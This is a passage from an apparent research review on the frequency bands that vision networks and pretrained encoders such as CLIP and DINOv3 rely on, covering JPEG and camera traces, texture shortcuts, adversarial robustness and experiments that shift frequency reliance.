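Using both methods nearly eliminated JPEG interference, although the probe could still predict the JPEG setting well above chance (17%). The corrective layer also made the manufacturer harder to predict, even though its training used only JPEG settings. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.7 points.

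The corrective layer often improved large pretrained models on corrupted photographs, renditions and sketches. Image-text models and supervised ConvNeXts gained most, while DINOv2 sometimes got worse. The augmentations raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. However, they also affect how networks use colour and texture, so the gain may not come from reduced sensitivity to the traces.

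### Which frequencies carry the traces?

The effect of blur suggests that at least some processing traces are at high frequencies, which blur removes. Camera traces may depend more on colour or coarser patterns, since blur alone had little effect on sensitivity to them. But colour jitter and greyscale don't target any frequency band. Blur could also reduce JPEG sensitivity indirectly, by making the network depend less on all the fine detail that JPEG alters.

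JPEG traces aren't confined to the highest frequencies either. For an ImageNet photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, the standard resizing to a height of 256 pixels shrinks each 8-pixel JPEG block to about 5.5 pixels. About 41 blocks fit across the 224-pixel crop, so the block pattern repeats at about 41 cycles per image, which is within the band that people use most to recognise objects. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* also describes JPEG compression as mainly a mid-frequency change, and a brightness shift as a zero-frequency change. People may miss a faint trace even at a frequency they see well.

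Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, trained five convolutional networks to tell two manufacturers' shampoo bottles apart by tiny differences in the printed codes. With a balanced set of cameras, accuracy was 93% to 98%. When the training photographs of each manufacturer's bottles came only from certain phones, accuracy on balanced test images fell to between 51% and 57%, because the networks had learned to recognise the phones.

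Jackson and colleagues then trained the networks to name the phone from a random square of 32 by 32 pixels, cut from a photograph 1,024 pixels wide. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 95%, compared with 20% for guessing. Any wave that completes a full cycle within such a square has a frequency of at least 32 cycles per image, so coarse layout can't explain the result, though average colour could contribute. In a separate test on larger images, randomising the colours hardly affected the networks that received full-resolution photographs, but it reduced the accuracy of the two that received 224-pixel copies from 95% to 77% and from 97% to 88%. Colour may therefore matter more when shrinking has removed the finest detail. Jackson and colleagues think the traces most likely come from the phones' built-in image processing, but they don't consider their results conclusive.

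Models trained to identify which dataset a photograph came from appear to use a wide range of frequencies. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank the images to 112 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes nearly everything above 56 cycles per image, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network still reached 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the paper concludes that low-level traces are not the main clue. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports high accuracy on both low-pass and high-pass filtered images. But datasets also differ in what their pictures show, so none of these results measures the effect of low-level traces alone.

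A more direct test would take two copies of a photograph saved with different JPEG settings, combine the low frequencies of one with the high frequencies of the other, and see which band determines the probe's answer. Neither Ramos and colleagues nor Stojnić and colleagues did this. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) applied the method to a different faint signal, the marks left by image generators, in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. They trained linear classifiers on DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 features to separate real photographs from generated ones, then used Stable Diffusion to make near-identical copies of real photographs and swapped frequency bands between each photograph and its copy.

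The low frequencies largely determined the answer. Hybrids with the copy's low frequencies and the photograph's high frequencies tended to be classified as generated, while hybrids with the opposite combination tended to be classified as real. Replacing only the very lowest frequencies of a copy with those of the photograph changed the answer to "real". *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) likewise found that a DINOv3 detector worked better on low-pass images than on high-pass ones.

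Generator marks may be very different from JPEG or camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues argue that sensitivity to metadata partly explains why some encoders detect generated images well, because the networks they tested with strong JPEG correlations did better on this task. But Cozzolino and colleagues found that the DINOv3 detector stayed fairly accurate after JPEG compression and resizing, so it probably doesn't depend much on the traces those operations alter. Their result shows that features from large pretrained models can reveal a mainly low-frequency signal that people can't see.

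## Does reliance move to other frequency bands?

Researchers have shifted small networks' reliance from one frequency band to another by changing the training images. Large pretrained models also differ in which bands they rely on, but nearly all the comparisons involve models that differ in several other ways too, so we can't conclude from them that scale shifted the reliance.

### What would count as a move

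If reliance moves, it falls in one band and rises in another. To find the cause, researchers need comparable models, ideally with the same architecture, size, input resolution and training images, so that only one thing differs. Two unrelated public models with different frequency profiles don't meet this standard.

Reporting results as shares can make reliance appear to move to another band when it has not risen in any band. Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 10 in the low band, 20 in the middle and 70 in the high band, while another has 10, 20 and 20. The low band's share is 10% in the first model and 20% in the second, although both are equally sensitive to low frequencies. Researchers usually report the spectra of perturbations and gradients as shares. Deletion tests avoid this problem because the accuracy losses from removing each band don't have to add up to a fixed total.

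A frequency-band test can also miss a model's switch from one signal to another within the same band, such as from fur texture to metadata traces.

### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture datasets

Şirin and colleagues studied images whose classes differ mainly in texture, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They say a network has a low-frequency shortcut if its accuracy depends disproportionately on a few of the lowest frequencies and if deleting those frequencies from both the training and test images makes a newly trained network more accurate on in-distribution images. The second condition is needed because a network may use a cue heavily when the cue is a good one. On satellite images and pictures of galaxies, for example, networks depended heavily on the lowest frequencies, but deleting those frequencies lowered accuracy by about 1%, so this reliance did not count as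 a shortcut.

The clearest numbers come from a set of about 30,000 photographs of ground surfaces in 40 classes. In a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the lowest-frequency component contributed 28%, measured as the accuracy lost without it. This component is the first diagonal of the cosine transform and holds one coefficient per colour channel, the channel's average. Deleting it removes the photograph's average brightness and colour but leaves every pattern in place.

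Deleting the lowest frequencies from the training and test images made Şirin and colleagues' network more accurate. Averaged over six training settings, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 76.0% when they deleted only the lowest component, which holds average brightness and colour, and to 76.8% when they deleted the lowest four. Removing average brightness and colour therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain. They suggest that the lowest frequencies mostly carry background features such as shading and camera effects, which would explain why a network generalises better without them. Across all the texture datasets, the gain was as large as 10%.

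To explain why a network would prefer a worse cue, Şirin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on how easily learned features suppress the learning of others. With the usual classification loss, the gradient that raises the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. If average colour alone brings p to 0.9 on a training image, the gradient is only a fifth of what it was at p = 0.5, and the network has little chance to learn finer patterns. Removing the easy cue lowers p, which makes the gradient large again.

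After this deletion, the contributions shifted towards higher frequencies and spread more evenly across them. This is good evidence that reliance moved, because the architecture and photographs were the same and the contributions were not measured as shares of a total. Tests on corrupted images also support this conclusion. Fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by up to 70%, and deleting the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Blur had little effect on the ordinary networks, but some of the new networks became more vulnerable to it as more low frequencies were deleted, as expected if they had come to depend on finer detail.

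Removing fine detail shifted reliance in the opposite direction, toward low frequencies. When Şirin and colleagues shrank the ground photographs from 224 to 56 pixels, which leaves nothing above 28 cycles per image, the contribution of the lowest component, average colour, rose from 28% to 47%. On tissue images it rose from 24% to 35%. They say this is because shrinking concentrates information in lower bands, but it hardly changes an image's average colour. It seems more likely that the networks relied more on average colour because they had less detail to use.

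The paper also concludes that higher frequencies have more predictive power than the lowest ones, where "higher" means anything above the first few components, not necessarily fine detail. In the same experiments, networks trained without most of the high-frequency components lost little or no accuracy. The most useful information may therefore be in the middle frequencies, or several bands may carry the same information.

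Vision transformers depended similarly on the lowest frequencies, but deletion helped them less consistently. It improved accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions were small ViTs trained on fabrics. ViT-Small still depended heavily on low frequencies after deletion, whereas ResNet-50 no longer did after losing a single component. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to the ViT's separate patches and to the fabric pictures, which show people wearing the clothes and so contain backgrounds and body shapes.

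Augmentation can also weaken frequency shortcuts. In experiments on ten ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues found that AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image alterations, partly prevented ResNet-18's frequency shortcuts for zebras and container ships. However, networks in these experiments still tended to find shortcuts that suited the altered images.

### The same test on pretrained models

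Şirin and colleagues then used the ground photographs to train linear classifiers on the frozen features of three large pretrained models. The table compares them with the ResNet-50 trained from scratch and lists the contributions of the lowest components in order of frequency.

| Model | Patch size | Contributions | Accuracy after deleting low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch | none | 28% (lowest only) | Rises by about 8 points |
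| DINOv2, 86 million parameters | 14 pixels | 6%, 5% | Rises by up to 1.5% |
| DINOv3, 840 million parameters | 16 pixels | 3%, 2.6% | Stable at first, then falls |
| CLIP, 151 million parameters | 32 pixels | 14%, 8%, 15%, 11% | Falls sharply |

The contributions for CLIP can't be added together, because each comes from deleting one component while the others remain. Still, they show that CLIP depends heavily on a very small part of the image's frequency content. The four lowest components hold only 10 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel, and none of their waves exceeds 1.5 cycles per image.

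By the paper's definition, DINOv2 has a weak low-frequency shortcut and CLIP has none, because deleting low frequencies makes CLIP less accurate. CLIP's dependence on them may even be reasonable if average colour and gradual changes in brightness help it tell grass from leaves. But in the second condition, ResNet-50 could learn new features from the altered photographs, while the pretrained models could adapt only their final linear classifier. CLIP may have lost accuracy because its frozen features handle such unusual images badly.

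Şirin and colleagues attribute DINOv3's low dependence to its size, and suggest that CLIP's high dependence comes from its lack of complex augmentations and from captions that describe objects broadly. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. DINOv3 also learned from far more images than DINOv2. CLIP's 151 million parameters include its text encoder, so its image encoder is about as large as DINOv2's, but its patches are more than twice as wide. The DINOv2 classifier was also trained with random crops and flips, while the CLIP classifier was trained without augmentation.

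Two models for tissue images are more closely matched in size. Hibou-L, trained on images alone, has 300 million parameters, and CONCH, trained on images and text, has 307 million. Both depended heavily on the lowest frequencies. When Şirin and colleagues removed these frequencies, Hibou-L's accuracy stayed near 90% at first, while CONCH's fell sharply from 82%. This agrees with the contrast between DINOv3 and CLIP, though Hibou-L and CONCH also had different training images.

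Results on high-pass images fit the same pattern. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, DINOv3 kept the largest share of its accuracy on these images and CLIP kept the smallest. So CLIP seems to rely more on low frequencies and less on high frequencies than DINOv3 does. This doesn't show that reliance moved between bands, because DINOv3 did not start with CLIP's frequency profile and then change.

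*HAFI-VLM* (2026) also found different profiles when it tracked frequencies through the layers of three large ViTs (a CLIP model, a DINOv2 model and a supervised model). Each model's profile was nearly the same across six benchmarks, but the profiles differed markedly between models, so pretraining probably matters more than the test images. However, the study analysed patch tokens, and with 14-pixel patches their grid can directly represent at most 8 cycles per image.

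CLIP's coarse profile doesn't seem to come from the last step, which maps the image features into the space shared with text. Kitessa and Zhao found that this step hardly changed how well linear probes could predict the power in each band. A preference for coarse content would have to arise earlier in the encoder, or in how the classifier uses the features.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective, because it trained CLIP and DINO encoders for a controlled comparison. DINO's features separated simple patterns such as grids, dots and checks more clearly than CLIP's. These patterns can have almost any frequency, so the result shows greater sensitivity to low-level patterns, but not necessarily to fine ones. *FastDINOv2* provides the closest evidence of a measured shift between frequency bands in a large-model recipe. Compared with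 standard DINOv2, its errors fell at low-to-middle frequencies and rose in part of the middle-to-high range. However, this is a change in sensitivity rather than reliance, and it was caused by a new training schedule with no increase in scale.

### Low-frequency weaknesses in vision transformers

If plain ViTs rely less on high frequencies than convolutional networks, they might be more vulnerable at low ones. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, looked for such a weakness using perturbations that changed an image's pixels directly, the strengths of its waves, or the waves' phases (their positions). They compared the models at equal overall distortion.

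ResNets were most vulnerable to pixel changes, while ViTs and Swin were most vulnerable to phase changes. The phase perturbations were concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the transformers. Restricting these perturbations to the highest frequency band made them more effective against ResNet-50 than using the whole spectrum, but it was the least effective option against ViT-B. The differences depended on the amount of distortion, and ViTs were roughly as robust to phase changes as ResNets when the typical pixel changed by less than about one brightness step out of 255.

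The test is biased towards low frequencies. Shifting the phase of a wave of strength A by an angle θ adds a wave of strength 2A·sin(θ/2), which is at most 2A. Coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so phase shifts can change them far more. This limit may partly explain why the transformers' perturbations were low-frequency. ResNet-50's perturbations were concentrated at high frequencies despite the limit, which is more surprising.

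ViT-B may also be vulnerable to phase changes because it relies more on phase, regardless of frequency. Kim and colleagues combined the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these hybrids to the class of the photograph that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. This could reflect a preference for recognisable structure, such as the alignment of edges, rather than for a particular frequency band.

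Differences in pretraining don't seem to explain the whole contrast between transformers and ResNets. The main comparison used transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and ResNets trained on standard ImageNet, but the trends were similar when all the models were trained on standard ImageNet. Training still mattered, because DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet when it learned partly from a convolutional network's outputs. A version trained without this teacher was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers.

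In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Chen and colleagues also found that the transformers were weak in the low and middle bands and the convolutional networks in the middle and high bands. Both studies therefore suggest that the two architectures are weak in different bands, but neither shows that architecture causes the difference, because the networks also differ in many other ways.

A separate experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence on whether reliance moves between frequency bands, because it used one architecture. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another on attacked images, then swapped frequency bands between clean and attacked test images. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked images reduced the accuracy of the normally trained network, while the low and middle frequencies reduced the accuracy of the network trained on attacked images.

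The weakness clearly moved to low frequencies, but the network may not have become more sensitive to them. An attack concentrates on whichever frequencies work best. If training on attacked images makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies, the low frequencies become the best remaining target even if the network is no more sensitive to them than before. Researchers could test this by adding the same low-frequency perturbations to the test images of networks trained with and without attacked images.

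### Is CLIP's sensitivity mainly high-frequency?

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that about 90% of the energy of CLIP's adversarial gradients is at middle and high frequencies, and interprets this as a bias towards those frequencies. This seems to contradict the results on ground photographs, but the middle and high bands also contain most of the coefficients, as the counting example at the start showed.

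To correct for this, we can compare the average energy per coefficient in the two bands. If E is the share of energy at low frequencies and c is the share of coefficients there, then

ratio = (E / c) / ((1 − E) / (1 − c))

A ratio of 1 means that an average low-frequency coefficient has as much gradient energy as an average coefficient in the rest of the spectrum. The paper doesn't state the boundary for its energy figures, but elsewhere it uses a low band that ends at 30 cycles per image and a filter with a radius of 40 cycles per image. The next table gives the ratio for both boundaries.

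| CLIP image encoder | Energy at low frequencies | Ratio, boundary at 30 | Ratio, boundary at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 9.8% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.0% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 10.7% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images | 5.2% | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Under either assumption, CLIP is at least about as sensitive to an average low-frequency coefficient as to an average higher-frequency one. The model with 336-pixel images has a smaller share of its energy at low frequencies, only 5.2%, because its larger images have more high-frequency coefficients. Correcting for this removes its apparently much stronger high-frequency bias.

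The uncorrected figure still matters for security because a perturbation can use the whole high band at once. In the same study, perturbations confined to low frequencies had to be about eight times as large as high-frequency ones to do the same damage. But models are also vulnerable to low-frequency changes. A different kind of attack, which altered the colours of the whole image, cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%, and according to the paper, low-pass filtering doesn't remove such changes.

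Sensitivity to high frequencies also doesn't mean that CLIP needs them to recognise ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed middle and high frequencies step by step, CLIP's features changed gradually for clean images but abruptly for attacked ones. They also tested a defence that low-pass filters every image, and its results on clean photographs give a rough measure of reliance. With ViT-B/16, the defence lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.3% on Caltech-101, a set of varied objects, from 63.9% to 58.1% on ImageNet, and from 65.2% to 54.0% on a set of car models. The encoder's reliance on fine detail therefore varied widely between tasks.

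CLIP relies heavily on the lowest frequencies of ground photographs and is also sensitive to small high-frequency perturbations. These results are compatible, and neither shows that CLIP's reliance moved from one frequency band to another during pretraining.

### Moving reliance on purpose

Shao and colleagues tested whether shifting a network's reliance to other frequency bands would make it more robust. They began with ResNet-18s that earlier researchers had trained to classify 50 ImageNet classes. Each network was also trained to make its final features resemble the responses of one of seven human visual areas to the same images. Networks trained to match later areas were more robust to adversarial perturbations.

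Each network's perturbation spectrum was compared, octave by octave, with that of an ordinary ResNet-18. The table's last column gives the rank correlation, across ten networks including three controls, between the change in an octave's share of the spectrum and the gain in robustness.

| Band, in cycles per image | Change in the brain-guided networks | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
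| Below 3.5 | Rose with guidance from later areas | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | Fell | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | Rose with guidance from later areas | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | Fell in all seven | −0.81 |

Because these are shares, a fall in the top octave had to produce a rise elsewhere. The share rose in the band that people use most, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, but fell in the octave from 7 to 14. A single score comparing "low" with "high" frequencies would hide this difference between the lower bands.

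These correlations might suggest that the human band makes networks robust, so Shao and colleagues tried to produce the same shift directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the phases outside a chosen band. All the waves kept their strengths, but only the chosen band still had recognisable structure. They trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights and tested them on unaltered photographs, with and without attacks.

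Perturbation spectra confirmed that each network's sensitivity had shifted towards the chosen band. The effects on robustness were quite different from what the correlations suggested:

- Biasing networks towards the human band made them less robust, and the stronger bias did more harm.
- Biasing them towards low frequencies had no effect or improved robustness modestly.
- Biasing them towards both the human band and frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image made them less robust than ordinary networks.

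In a further test, Shao and colleagues randomised only the human band. Robustness fell, but less than when they randomised only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles, so the human band was not especially necessary for robustness either.

The size of the shifts is also evidence against frequency as the main explanation for the robustness gains. The brain-guided networks became noticeably more robust although their frequency profile changed only slightly, while the profile of the networks with a low-frequency bias changed much more and their robustness improved little. Most of the biased networks' features were also no more similar to brain activity than an ordinary network's. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like features.

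This is the best evidence that researchers can move a network's sensitivity to a chosen band, since the architecture and training recipe were otherwise the same. It doesn't directly show that reliance moved, because the researchers measured perturbations and did not delete bands from clean test images. The networks were also small and learned only 50 classes. Repeating the experiment on a large pretrained model, with a deletion test before and after, would show whether the bands it relies on in ordinary photographs change as easily.
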